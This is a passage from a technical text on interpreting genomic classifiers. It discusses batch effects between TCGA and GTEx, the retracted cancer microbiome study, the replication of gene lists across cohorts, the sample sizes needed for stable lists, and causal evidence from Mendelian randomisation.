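A network trained on these samples will rely heavily on G. A faithful attribution will therefore rank G above R, and retraining the network will give the same ranking. Testing on randomly held-out samples will not reveal the problem, because 90% of the tumours among them also come from laboratory 1.

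Shuffling all the labels, as in the null comparisons described earlier, doesn't show that G is an artefact either, because it breaks the link between class and laboratory. Shuffling the labels separately within each laboratory keeps that link, so the average difference in G between "tumour" and "normal" stays at 1.6 units, while the difference in R falls from 1 to 0.64. Part of the difference in R remains because most samples in laboratory 1 are tumours. If a gene scores as highly after this shuffle as before it, its score may come entirely from differences between laboratories.

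### Tumours from TCGA and normal tissue from GTEx

Many cancer studies have a similar design. TCGA collected thousands of tumours but few normal samples, so researchers add normal tissue from GTEx. *Cancer-testis antigen CEP55 serves as a prognostic biomarker*, for example, uses 9,807 tumours from TCGA and 7,873 normal samples, 7,146 of them from GTEx. A classifier that only distinguished TCGA samples from GTEx samples would label every tumour and 91% of the normal samples correctly. Surgeons removed the TCGA tumours from living patients, while most GTEx tissue comes from people who had died.

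Reprocessing all the reads together removes only differences that come from software, such as different versions of the human reference genome, although the same study describes it as a correction for batch effects. *Unifying cancer and normal RNA sequencing data from different sources* (Wang et al., 2018) corrects for batch effects in a further step after uniform processing, and compares bladder, prostate and thyroid samples from the two projects at each stage.

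The comparative analysis by Bontonou and colleagues includes two breast datasets with different healthy samples. The combined dataset, which includes GTEx tissue, has 1,092 tumours and 292 healthy samples. The other comes entirely from TCGA and has 1,097 tumours and 113 samples of the tissue around them. Balanced accuracy was 99.4% on the combined data and 99.5% on the TCGA data alone, so breast tumours differ enough from nearby tissue to be classified almost perfectly without any differences between projects. But the network trained on the combined data may still use those differences, even though it doesn't need them, so genes that rank highly in the combined data but not in the TCGA data are suspect.

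Differences between tissue next to a tumour and tissue from a healthy person may be biological rather than technical. *Gastric Normal Adjacent Mucosa Versus Healthy and Cancer Tissues* reports such differences in the stomach. However, its 162 healthy samples came from GTEx, so differences between them and the 32 adjacent samples could also come from the project.

### What batch correction can repair

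The simplest batch correction takes each gene's average within a laboratory and subtracts it from that laboratory's measurements of the gene. A second kind estimates the laboratory's effect by comparing tumours with tumours and normal samples with normal samples across laboratories, and subtracts only that effect. In the example with genes G and R, the average differences between tumours and normal samples are as follows.

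| | Gene G | Gene R |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 1.6 | 1 |
| After subtracting each laboratory's average | 0 | 0.36 |
| After subtracting the effect estimated within each class | 0 | 1 |

Both methods remove the artefact, but the first also removes 64% of the real difference, because laboratory 1's high average is partly due to its larger number of tumours.

The second method depends on the 100 tumours in laboratory 2 and the 100 normal samples in laboratory 1. Because these samples are few, its estimate of the laboratory effect contains random error, and subtracting that estimate creates a false difference between the classes. For a gene with no real differences, the false difference is typically 1.67 times as large as the one that chance would produce without correction. It is small for any single gene, but a network can add up such differences over thousands of genes. If the analyst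 corrects the data before splitting them, the held-out samples contain the same false differences, which therefore appear real when tested on those samples.

In the blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses*, Tonkin-Hill (2023) assigned made-up disease labels to 200 simulated samples in four batches, then corrected for batch effects with a method that used those labels. The correction worked well when the labels were unrelated to the batches. When one label was much more common in some batches than in others, the corrected samples clustered by the made-up disease. Researchers who test for differential expression usually avoid this problem by including the batch in the statistical model and using corrected values only for plots.

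If one laboratory processed all the tumours and another processed all the normal samples, no correction can separate biological differences from laboratory ones. Subtracting each laboratory's average also removes any average difference between tumour and normal tissue, and the second method has nothing to compare. *Integrated multi-omics analysis and machine learning identify G protein-coupled receptor-related signatures* has nearly this design, with sarcomas from TCGA and normal fat and muscle from GTEx. It applies ComBat, a common correction method, to the two sources. A separate cohort of 44 tumours and 18 normal samples is a more useful safeguard.

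### Cancer types predicted from microbes

The best-known case of such an error involves microbial reads rather than human genes. Sequencing a tumour can pick up genetic material from bacteria and viruses in it. Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, searched 18,116 TCGA samples for such reads. They counted reads for 1,993 microbial genera, normalised the counts to reduce batch effects, and trained gradient-boosted decision trees to recognise each of 33 cancer types. Most of the models were between 95% and 100% accurate. The paper appeared in *Nature*, was cited about 600 times and helped launch the company Micronoma.

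Poore and colleagues knew about batch effects and contamination, and ran several filters, the strictest of which discarded about 92% of the reads. They also split the samples randomly into two halves, processed each half separately, and tested each half's models on the other half, with highly similar performance. This rules out leakage between the halves, but not a problem that both halves share. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that ten of the cancer types came from a single sequencing centre, the University of North Carolina. A random split leaves this link between cancer type and sequencing centre in both halves.

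The team also used feature importance as evidence that the models had learned biology. The genus of human papillomavirus, which causes cervical cancer, was the most important feature for recognising that cancer, and the genus of hepatitis B virus ranked second for liver cancer. But after the strictest filter, the top features of many models made no biological sense. *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) lists examples.

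| Cancer | Top-ranked genus | Where it normally occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenocortical carcinoma | *Hepandensovirus* | Crustaceans |
| Bladder | *Leucothrix* | Seaweed |
| Cervical | *Velarivirus* | Grapevines |
| Colon | *Tritimovirus* | Cereals |
| Prostate | *Ignicoccus* | Hydrothermal vents |
| Uveal melanoma | *Thalassomonas* | Diseased coral |

The top-ranked features led by wide margins. In the model for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, the crustacean virus had an importance of 9,431, compared with 973 for the next feature.

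### Human reads and informative zeros

In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the original reads and found two errors. The first was that most of the "microbial" reads were human. Poore and colleagues had started with reads that did not match the human reference genome, but this filter missed millions of human reads. They then compared the reads with a database that lacked the human genome but included thousands of unfinished bacterial genomes, some containing human DNA mislabelled as bacterial. One bladder tumour had 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads in the original data and one in the reanalysis.

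In *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the original counts were at least 56 times too high. They also object to the use of RNA sequencing, which supplied 13,285 of the 18,116 samples. The laboratories had selected RNA with a long tail, which human messenger RNA has but bacterial RNA lacks, so any bacterial reads in those samples are almost certainly contamination.

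The second error arose in normalisation. *Hepandensovirus* had no reads in 17,624 of 17,625 samples and two reads in the remaining one. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma had the value 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other samples had a value that low. A single threshold on the normalised values for this virus therefore almost identifies the cancer, even though nobody had detected the virus in it.

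To see how much such values could explain, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 genera for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original training code. The resulting classifiers had a median sensitivity of 94% and median specificity of 90%. Fourteen of the 32 were at least as accurate as the original models.

A zero can gain information in a simple way. The first step of the normalisation, called Voom, adds half a read to every count, divides by the sample's total and takes a logarithm:

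$$\log_2\!\left(\frac{0+0.5}{\text{total}+1}\times 10^6\right).$$

A zero becomes 2.3 with 100,000 total reads and −1 with a million. The value of an absent virus therefore depends on the total number of reads, which can differ between cancers and sequencing centres. A second step adjusts the values for centre and other technical variables. Because centre and cancer type are closely linked, this adjustment can also shift the values differently for different cancers.

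### The reply and the retraction

In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original conclusions. They pointed out that the normalisation had never received the cancer type as an input. They also trained separate models for each of seven sequencing centres, on raw and on normalised data. The two sets of models performed equally well and ranked the genera similarly. Only about 1% of the genomes in their database contained human sequence, and removing every affected genus barely changed the results.

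This is good evidence that the raw counts also differed between cancer types within a centre, so normalisation cannot have created the whole signal. It is weaker evidence that the differences came from microbes in the tumours, because samples sequenced at one centre still came from different hospitals, which may have introduced different contaminants. In 1,809 samples from 16 cancer types, Tonkin-Hill corrected for the hospital and for microbial reads in normal tissue. A boosted-tree model then identified the cancer type in 6% of cases, while always guessing the most common type would have been right in 11%. But hospital and cancer type are linked too, so this correction could have removed a real signal, as Tonkin-Hill acknowledges.

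Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, dispute that informative zeros prove an error. Their transformation divides each count by an average over the same sample, so it uses no labels or data from other samples. It also made nearly absent genera predictive in three of the four examples from Gihawi and colleagues. In those three, the cancer samples differed from the others in microbial diversity, and the transformed zeros reflected that difference. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, answers that the 2023 paper never relied on this argument alone, and stands by all its findings.

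The dispute about the mechanism matters little for interpreting a feature ranking, because a faithful attribution would rank *Hepandensovirus* first under either explanation. Austin and Korem agree with Gihawi and colleagues that the virus is probably not in the tumours and that its score should not be read as biology. The score is either a measure of the whole sample labelled as one virus, as Austin and Korem argue, or a by-product of processing, as Gihawi and colleagues argue.

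*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduced in *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), states that expert review had confirmed problems with some findings and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Rob Knight, who led the study, called the retraction warranted but maintained that the main conclusions are true. More than a dozen other studies had used the data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who wrote one of them, explain in a *Retraction Note* that they could not reproduce their results with an updated pipeline.

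Some microbial signals remained. Ge and colleagues found more than 1,000 HPV reads in 50 of 64 cervical tumours, but almost none in most of the 66 non-tumour samples. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* concludes that many reported links are unreliable but that others are reliable.

The models in this case were boosted trees, and the features were ranked by the trees' own importance scores. A neural network might not have used *Hepandensovirus*, because a network's output usually changes gradually, while a tree can split at any threshold, however narrow the gap. Other artefacts were much larger. For *Ignicoccus*, the median raw count was 1 read in prostate cancer and 0 in other cancers, but after normalisation the medians were 5.82 and 4.49 on a log2 scale, a 2.5-fold difference that a neural network could easily learn. The error was in the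 data, so changing the model or the attribution method would not have removed it.

### Differences in cell composition

A gene can also rank highly because the samples contain different mixtures of cells. This is real biology, but it may answer a different question from the one the researcher asked. In bulk sequencing, the measured level of a gene is approximately

$$x=\sum_k p_k e_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the sample's RNA that comes from cell type $k$, and $e_k$ is the gene's level in those cells. Suppose a gene has a level of 100 in immune cells and 0 in all others. If immune cells supply 10% of the RNA in normal tissue and 30% in tumours, the measured level rises from 10 to 30. Similarly, healthy breast contains a lot of fat, so genes specific to fat cells will look strongly reduced in a tumour that contains little of it.

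Genes that reflect a tumour's mix of cell types can help diagnose cancer, but they would mislead someone looking for a drug target inside tumour cells. Unlike a laboratory's batch effect, a difference in cell composition can reappear in every hospital, so replication does not rule it out. An analyst can estimate the proportions of cell types from marker genes or microscope slides and compare tumours with similar proportions. But if immune cells entering the tumour are part of the disease process, adjusting for them removes some of what the study is looking for. Composition can also differ for technical reasons, for instance if surgeons at one hospital cut out more of the surrounding tissue.

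Single-cell sequencing avoids averaging across cells, but it still has batch effects. The blood dataset that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used has roughly 575 cells per donor. In a task such as separating patients from healthy people, all of a donor's cells share a label and usually a batch. If an analyst splits the cells at random, almost every donor will appear in both the training and the test set, and a network can do well by recognising donors. Splitting by donor prevents this, but the network can still do well by recognising the clinic if all the patients came from one clinic and the healthy people came from elsewhere. Cell types are a safer target, since one donor supplies cells of many types.

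### Looking for artefacts with attributions

Feature rankings helped to uncover the errors in the cancer microbiome data. The models' accuracy alone gave no reason for suspicion, but deep-sea organisms ranked among their key features, so Gihawi and colleagues examined the models closely.

Technical artefacts are rarely obvious from a gene expression classifier's attributions, because every input is a human gene, but there are subtler clues. If genes on the Y chromosome rank highly in a breast cancer classifier, the two classes probably contain different proportions of men. If genes that respond to a loss of blood supply rank highly, the classifier may be detecting how long the tissue was kept before freezing.

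A more systematic check is to train a second network to recognise the source instead of the disease, for example to distinguish normal breast tissue in TCGA from normal breast tissue in GTEx. Genes that rank highly in both networks may reflect data artefacts. The check requires samples of the same class from both sources, and it can detect only the effects of recorded sources. It can also flag genes that differ between sources for biological reasons, since tissue beside a tumour may differ biologically from healthy tissue.

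The absence of suspicious genes from a list is much weaker evidence that the data are sound than their presence is of a technical problem. A batch effect can raise the measured level of a well-known cancer gene as easily as that of an obscure one, and few researchers would question a breast cancer list with the oestrogen receptor at the top.

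## Replication across cohorts

If a gene ranks highly only because of how one laboratory handled its samples, data from another laboratory can expose the problem. Researchers therefore often try a network on a second cohort, samples that other people collected at other sites, and report that their findings "replicated". That word can refer to three different tests.

### Prediction, explanation and reselection

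| Test | Where the network is trained | What the analyst compares |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Old cohort only | The old network's predictions with the true classes in the new cohort |
| Explanation | Old cohort only | The old network's top genes in old and new samples |
| Reselection | Each cohort separately | The top genes of the old network with those of a network trained afresh on the new cohort |

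Only reselection, which trains a new network from scratch on the new cohort, tests whether the gene list replicates. Suppose genes G and H have identical levels in every tumour in both cohorts, and the original network puts all its weight on G. In the new cohort, that network predicts just as well and G tops the list again, so the list passes the prediction and explanation tests. The new network might use H instead, and the list would then fail reselection.

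The explanation test is easy to pass because the weights stay fixed. In a linear model, each gene's score is $w_i(x_i-x'_i)$, so a gene with a very large weight will score highly in any cohort where its level varies. If the analyst averages absolute scores over all the new samples, the calculation doesn't use the class labels, so assigning them at random would produce the same list.

Reselection can also succeed when prediction fails. Suppose the new laboratory's kit doubles the measured level of every gene. The old network's thresholds would be wrong, and it might classify every sample as a tumour. A network trained on the new laboratory's data would learn suitable thresholds and could still select the same genes.

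### One tissue classifier in two datasets

Yap, Johnston and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data*, checked their gene lists against a second dataset. They trained a convolutional network to recognise 47 healthy tissues from the expression of 18,884 genes in 16,651 GTEx samples. They held out 50 samples per tissue for testing and added synthetic samples to the rest until all tissues were equally common. The network averaged an F1 score of 96.1% on the held-out samples. This score combines the share of a tissue's samples that the network identifies with the share of its predictions for that tissue that are correct.

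They then computed GradientSHAP scores for the correctly classified test samples, took each gene's median score in each tissue, and kept the top 103 genes per tissue. The 47 lists have 4,841 entries but only 2,423 different genes. A standard test for differential expression, edgeR, also identified 98.6% of these genes in at least one tissue.

That percentage is high partly because edgeR identified 7,854 of the 18,884 genes in at least one tissue, so about 42% of randomly chosen genes would also have matched. In a stricter comparison within each tissue, 3,499 of the 4,841 entries (72%) matched, compared with about 3% for random lists. Although lower, this percentage is stronger evidence that the network's top genes are associated with their tissues. Most of the entries that didn't match differed significantly between tissues, but by less than the 16-fold change that Yap and colleagues required.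 Both analyses used GTEx samples, so their agreement doesn't show that the result replicates in another cohort.

They also tested how well the 2,423 top genes separate the tissues when samples are clustered without using the tissue labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the clusters scored 0.850. Ten random sets of 2,423 genes scored between 0.824 and 0.834, and all genes together scored 0.836. The top genes did slightly better, but tissues differ so much that almost any large set of genes can separate them.

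The second dataset came from the Human Protein Atlas, a project that maps gene and protein activity in human tissues. It contained 126 samples from 21 tissues, with three to nine samples per tissue. The network passed the prediction test, classifying all but five samples correctly. Those five were fat samples that it labelled as breast, and two of them had come from the breast.

Yap and colleagues next computed the top 103 genes for each tissue in the new samples. Between 20 and 63 of them matched the GTEx list for the same tissue, with a median of 41. Two random lists of this length would share $103^2/18{,}884\approx 0.6$ genes on average. But the same network produced both lists, with the same weights and GTEx training samples as the baselines. The result is therefore part of the explanation test, and it cannot show whether a network trained on the Human Protein Atlas would select these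 genes.

The overlap expected by chance, 0.6 genes, is also too low a baseline. The number of genes that appear in several lists implies that the lists for two *different* GTEx tissues share about four genes on average. Lists from untrained networks would probably also overlap by more than 0.6 genes, because genes that are unusually active in the liver are unusually active there in both datasets. The median overlap of 41 genes is still far above four, so the network clearly responded to similar features of each tissue in both datasets.

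About 60% of the top genes changed even though the network stayed the same. Medians over three to nine samples are noisy, and the two projects processed their tissue differently, so either could explain the change. One could test this by drawing equally small groups from the GTEx test samples and counting how many of the 103 genes recur. A count of about 41 would mean that the small groups explain the change, while differences between the projects would be the likelier cause if 80 recurred.

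### Cancer signatures with few genes in common

Researchers were concerned about whether the same genes would be selected again long before they tried to explain neural networks. In the early 2000s, several teams used microarrays, chips that measure thousands of genes at once, to find genes that predict the outcome of breast cancer. Their lists hardly overlapped. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, report that one team's list of 456 genes shared 17 with another team's list of 231 and only two with a third team's list.

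The teams had used different chips, patients and statistics, so the disagreement might have been technical. Two studies in 2005 showed that it also arises within a single dataset. In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) reanalysed data from seven published cancer studies. They randomly split the patients into training and validation groups many times, rather than once as is usual, and repeated the analysis for each split. Few genes appeared consistently. According to a summary by Bischoff (2005), in *Funktionelle Genomik und Tumorprognose*, patient classification was very unreliable in five of the seven studies, and all seven had published overly optimistic results because of inadequate validation.

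Ein-Dor and colleagues examined one of the breast cancer datasets in more detail. It has 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. The original team had ranked the genes by their correlation with whether the cancer spread within five years, and built a classifier from the top 70. Ein-Dor and colleagues built further classifiers from the next 70 genes, the 70 after that, and so on. Seven of these predicted the outcome as well as the top 70 did, including one that used genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 random splits, more than 70% of the splits produced at least one lower-ranked set that did as well as the top 70.

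They then drew groups of 77 patients from the 96 and compared the top-70 lists from each pair of groups.

| How the groups were drawn | Genes shared, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Each patient at most once per group | 33.7 |
| With repeats (bootstrapping) | 12.2 |
| Expected for random lists | 0.8 |

Any two groups in the first row share at least 58 patients, yet their lists differ in more than half of their genes. Bootstrapping approximates separate cohorts more realistically, but even 12.2 is probably too high. Bootstrapping treats the 96 patients as the whole population, so correlations that arose by chance in these patients count as real and tend to recur across resamples.

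The top-ranked genes differ between cohorts because many genes have similar correlations with the outcome. About 1,234 genes were associated with it, at an expected false discovery rate of 10%. Their correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and a gene's correlation typically varied by about 0.1 from one group of 77 patients to another. A gene with a true correlation of 0.35 could therefore easily have a measured correlation of 0.25 in one cohort and 0.45 in the next. It would be associated with the outcome in both, but might rank in the top ten in one and below several hundred other genes in the other. It is therefore much easier for a listed gene to remain associated with the outcome in a new cohort than to be selected again.

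### How many patients a stable list needs

Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that two breast cancer gene lists would typically share half their genes only if each came from several thousand patients. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, explain a closely related argument that compares a measured list with the true one.

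Let $\rho_i$ be the correlation between gene $i$ and the outcome in the whole population of patients. A study with $n$ patients measures $\rho_i$ with error. After a transformation due to the statistician Ronald Fisher,

$$r_i=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+\rho_i}{1-\rho_i},$$

which hardly changes small correlations, the error has approximately a normal distribution with variance $1/(n-3)$, whatever the true value. The measured scores in six cancer datasets also followed a normal distribution, so Zuk and colleagues assume that the true scores do too, with some variance $\sigma_q^2$. The correlation between the scores of the same genes in two separate studies is then

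$$c=\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\frac{1}{n-3}} .$$

For example, suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.07 and each study lists the 1% of genes with the largest absolute scores. The formula then gives these overlaps.

| Patients per study | Typical error of a score | Overlap with the true list | Overlap between two studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 13% | 4% |
| 300 | 0.06 | 30% | 15% |
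| 1,000 | 0.03 | 53% | 38% |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | 71% | 60% |

With 100 patients, a gene needs a measured score of about 0.32 to make the list. Only about a third of the variation in measured scores between genes reflects real differences, so a gene at that threshold has an expected true score of about 0.10. Such a gene made the list largely by chance and is unlikely to make it again in a second study. Two studies agree with each other less than either agrees with the truth, because both contain errors.

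In the datasets Zuk and colleagues analysed, overlap with the true list reached about 50% only with around 1,000 patients. The published lists came from a few hundred patients or fewer.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the task, because $c$ depends only on $\sigma_q^2(n-3)$. If the true correlations are spread five times as widely, a study needs about 1/25 as many samples for the same overlap. A network that separates liver from lung, or tumours from healthy tissue, might therefore give a fairly stable list with 100 samples. One that predicts survival could need well over 2,000. So a stable list of liver genes is little evidence that a list of survival genes will replicate.

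Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, tested the 2006 forecast on 1,372 breast cancer samples pooled from eight datasets that used the same type of chip. For each sample size, Kim drew 200 random subsets, ranked the genes by how strongly they predicted survival, and compared the top 100. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 patients and 16.56% with 600. Kim considers the forecast well supported, since it had put the number of patients needed at 500 to 800 for 20% overlap and 2,000 to 3,000 for 50%.

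The agreement is somewhat weaker than it seems. Two random subsets of 600 patients out of 1,372 have about 262 patients in common, which raises the overlap between their gene lists. The subsets also come from the same eight datasets, whereas separate cohorts may differ in their patients, treatments and laboratories. Two separate cohorts of 600 would probably share fewer than 16 of their top 100 genes.

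Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, argues instead that the calculation can overestimate how many patients are needed. The calculation assumes that the errors in genes' measured correlations with the outcome are independent, but if two genes rise and fall together, so do their errors. Jacobovic proves that this assumption conflicts with the rest of the model if expression levels are normally distributed. A simulation also shows that the original check on the assumptions can miss severe violations and lead to an overestimate of the sample size. An overestimate makes sense because an error that shifts many genes together changes their ranking less than independent errors do. However, Kim's overlaps in real data were low even though the subsets shared patients, so the forecast does not look far too pessimistic for breast cancer.

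Studying more patients would not necessarily make the most important genes rank highest. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggest that breast cancer may consist of subgroups, each with its own "master" genes. Suppose a gene has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome in a fifth of patients and none in the rest. Its correlation over all patients is about $0.2\times 0.6=0.12$, so hundreds of genes with weak effects in everybody would rank above it. A very large study would reproduce that ranking. In Kim's data, restricting the analysis to tumours with oestrogen receptors reduced one method's prediction error from 38.7% to 35.9% with 200 training samples, which is modest evidence that subgroups matter.

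These calculations also leave out errors specific to neural networks. The older studies ranked each gene by a fixed formula, so the same patients always gave the same list. A network's list can also change with the random seed, and co-expressed genes can swap places in it. The overlap for networks is therefore likely to be lower than in the table above, unless the analyst averages over many training runs.

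### Different genes, same predictions

Many clinicians cared more about whether two tests would classify a patient the same way than about whether their gene lists matched. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2006), in *Concordance among Gene-Expression–Based Predictors for Breast Cancer*, applied five published models to the same 295 breast tumours. Four of the five predicted survival and largely agreed on which patients were at high risk; the exception used the ratio of only two genes. The two models closest to clinical use, the 70-gene profile and the recurrence score, agreed on 239 of the 295 patients (81%), although their lists share only one gene, *SCUBE2*.

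Because both models put more than 60% of patients in the high-risk group, two unrelated models with the same proportions would agree on about 53% of patients by chance. Part of the remaining agreement comes from tumours without oestrogen receptors, which nearly all the models classed as high-risk. But among the 225 patients whose tumours had the receptor, the two models still agreed on 77%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

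Fan and colleagues conclude that reproducibility should be judged by agreement on individual patients rather than by overlap between gene lists. This is right for a diagnostic test but irrelevant to the biology, because two models can agree through a process that neither list identifies. In the earlier example of random signatures, the average of 100 genes, each almost useless alone, had a correlation of 0.90 with cell division. If two such sets share no genes and each splits the patients at the median, they will put 80% of the patients in the same half. That is nearly the agreement Fan and colleagues found, and it does not require any of the 200 genes to have a special role.

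Kim's results show the same contrast. Classifiers trained on different subsets of 300 patients agreed on 94.61% of predictions for the same test patients, but top-100 gene lists shared only about 17 genes, even with 600 patients. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifiers used every gene that passed a significance threshold, not only the top 100. High agreement also does not imply accuracy, because classifiers can make the same mistakes. Kim's best classifiers, trained on 500 samples, still misclassified 34.66% of patients, compared with 50% for guessing.

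### Do pathways replicate better than genes?

After the lists were found to share so few genes, their proponents argued that the lists still captured the same biological processes, as Drier and Domany recount in *Do Two Machine-Learning Based Prognostic Signatures for Breast Cancer*. This is plausible, because if a network can use any of ten co-expressed genes, two cohorts may yield different genes from the same pathway. But grouping genes raises the apparent agreement even between unrelated lists.

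Counting the pathways that two gene lists share can make random lists appear to agree strongly. With 15,000 genes and 50 pathways of 200 genes each, a random list of 100 genes contains at least one gene from about 37 pathways, and two such lists both contain genes from about 27. Enrichment analysis avoids this error, but comparing top-ranked pathways can lead to a similar one. Two random top-10 lists drawn from 50 pathways share two pathways on average, or 20%, whereas two random top-100 lists drawn from 15,000 genes share less than 1% of their genes.

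The correlation between cohorts allows a fairer comparison, since having fewer items to rank does not by itself raise it. The following values assume 100 patients per cohort and the same spread of true scores as before. Each pathway's score is the average over its 20 genes.

| What the analyst ranks | Correlation between two cohorts |
|---|---|
| Single genes | 0.32 |
| Groups of 20 unrelated genes | 0.32 |
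| Pathways whose genes share one true score and have independent errors | 0.90 |
| The same pathways, but with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.48 |

Averaging the genes in a pathway helps if they have similar relationships with the outcome. If they are unrelated, averaging shrinks the real differences between groups as much as the errors. The gain is much smaller when the genes are co-expressed, because their errors are correlated. Pathways can therefore genuinely replicate better than individual genes, but the improvement may be modest.

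To test whether the pathways themselves matter, the analyst can replace each one with a random group of the same size whose genes are equally co-expressed. If the correlation between cohorts is 0.48 for the real pathways and 0.47 for the random groups, the improvement comes from pooling co-expressed genes and is not evidence for the pathway database. With neural networks, adding up the signed scores of a pathway's genes is also safer than using the score of a hidden neuron named after the pathway, because networks that make identical predictions can rank such neurons differently.

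A pathway that passes this comparison may still be uninformative. In breast cancer, the expression of so many genes correlates with cell division that very different gene lists will be linked to it in every cohort, so finding that link again adds nothing new. A more specific finding, for example that one signalling pathway matters beyond its link to cell division, would need to replicate after adjustment for cell division.

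### Testing reselection with neural networks

A reselection test of a network's attributions has to separate differences between cohorts from instability within each cohort. The analyst can split each cohort into two halves with no shared patients, train many networks on each half, and average the attributions over those networks. Comparing halves of the same cohort shows how much agreement is possible with that number of samples, and comparing halves of different cohorts shows how much of that agreement remains when the patients and laboratory change. The analyst could interpret hypothetical overlaps between top-100 lists as follows.

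| Within a cohort | Between cohorts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 80 genes | 75 genes | The list replicates |
| 80 genes | 20 genes | The cohorts differ in patients, tissue handling or the definition of the classes |
| 20 genes | 18 genes | The samples are too few, or many genes are interchangeable |

In the last case, the low overlap is not evidence that the cohorts differ, and collecting a third cohort of the same size would not help much. Without the comparison within cohorts, the last two cases look almost the same.

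The cohorts must also stay separate until the end of the analysis. If the analyst corrects them together for batch effects, using the class labels, the correction can create the same false differences between classes in both. Each cohort needs its own baseline too, such as its healthy samples. If the baseline comes from only one laboratory, any gene that the other laboratory measures differently can receive a high score.

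A gene list that replicates in a second cohort can still contain artefacts if both cohorts share a design flaw. For example, if both take tumours from living patients and healthy tissue from people who have died, genes whose expression changes after death can rank highly in both. A second cohort is therefore most useful if its researchers used a different collection method, such as taking tumours and healthy tissue during the same operations.

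## Experiments that change gene activity

A gene can rank highly in every training run and cohort, and its activity can differ clearly between patients and healthy people, even if changing that activity would not affect the disease. Expression data show only which genes' activity correlates with the disease. To show that a gene causes the disease, researchers need an experiment that changes the gene's activity, or genetic data that approximate such an experiment.

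### Causes, responses and shared causes

Apart from chance and artefacts, a gene's expression can be associated with a disease for three reasons: the gene may cause the disease, the disease may change the gene's expression, or another factor may affect both. The second is common. *Genes and Diseases* points out that the expression profile of a damaged tissue partly reflects immune cells that have moved in and the tissue's attempts to restore lost functions.

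A classifier can give all three kinds of gene the same weight. Let $D$ be the severity of a disease, and let a person count as ill if $D$ is above zero:

$$D=A+C+e_1,\qquad S=C,\qquad R=D+e_2.$$

Gene A causes the disease. Inflammation, $C$, makes the disease worse and also switches on gene S, which has no effect of its own. Gene R responds to the disease. The sum $A+S$ estimates severity with error $e_1$, and $R$ estimates it with error $e_2$. $A$, $C$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent standard normal variables. Because the two errors have the same variance, the best estimate is the average, $(A+S+R)/2$, and the best classifier depends only on this average. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros then gives the following scores for the estimate.

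| Gene | Weight | Mean absolute score | Change in severity if a laboratory raises the gene by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (cause) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 |
| S (shared cause) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| R (response) | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 |

R gets the highest score because its level varies twice as much as the others. More samples from the same population would not change this ranking.

R is the right choice for a diagnostic test because its correlation with severity is 0.87, compared with 0.58 for A. A marker doesn't have to be causal to be useful. For example, doctors diagnose heart attacks from troponin, a protein that leaks out of dying heart muscle, though troponin in the blood does not cause the attack. But a drug that lowered R would not help patients, because R does not cause the disease.

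A causal gene can also score zero. Suppose gene A switches on gene B, and B causes the disease. Let $B=A+e_1$ and $D=B+e_2$, where $D$ is disease severity and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent noise. Once a network has B, A adds no information, so the best predictor gives A no weight, even though raising A by one unit would raise severity by one unit. A gene that every sample expresses at the same level also scores zero, even if it is essential to the disease. A gene can also score zero if a mutation disables its protein without changing how much of its RNA the cell makes.

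### Evidence from inherited variants

People inherit their genetic variants before they develop a disease, so the disease cannot have caused the variants. Mendelian randomisation uses this fact to estimate how a gene's expression affects a trait. If a variant raises the gene's expression by one unit and the trait by 0.2 units, the estimated effect is 0.2, provided the variant affects the trait only through that gene. The same method can estimate the trait's effect on the gene's expression, using variants that influence the trait.

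Porcu, Sadler and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially expressed genes reflect disease-induced rather than disease-causing changes in the transcriptome*, estimated how gene expression affects traits such as body mass index (BMI) and blood fats, and how those traits affect gene expression. They then compared the estimates with ordinary correlations between the traits and gene expression in blood. For genes whose correlation with BMI was above 0.1 in absolute value, they attribute 17% of the correlation to the effect of BMI on the genes, none to the effect of the genes on BMI, and 83% to shared causes. For triglycerides, a type of blood fat, the shares were 10%, 0% and 90%.

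These figures are averages, so individual genes may still affect BMI. The share attributed to shared causes is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it also includes any effect that the variants failed to capture, such as one that occurs in the brain but not in blood. Still, the results suggest that few of the genes whose expression in blood predicts BMI affect it.

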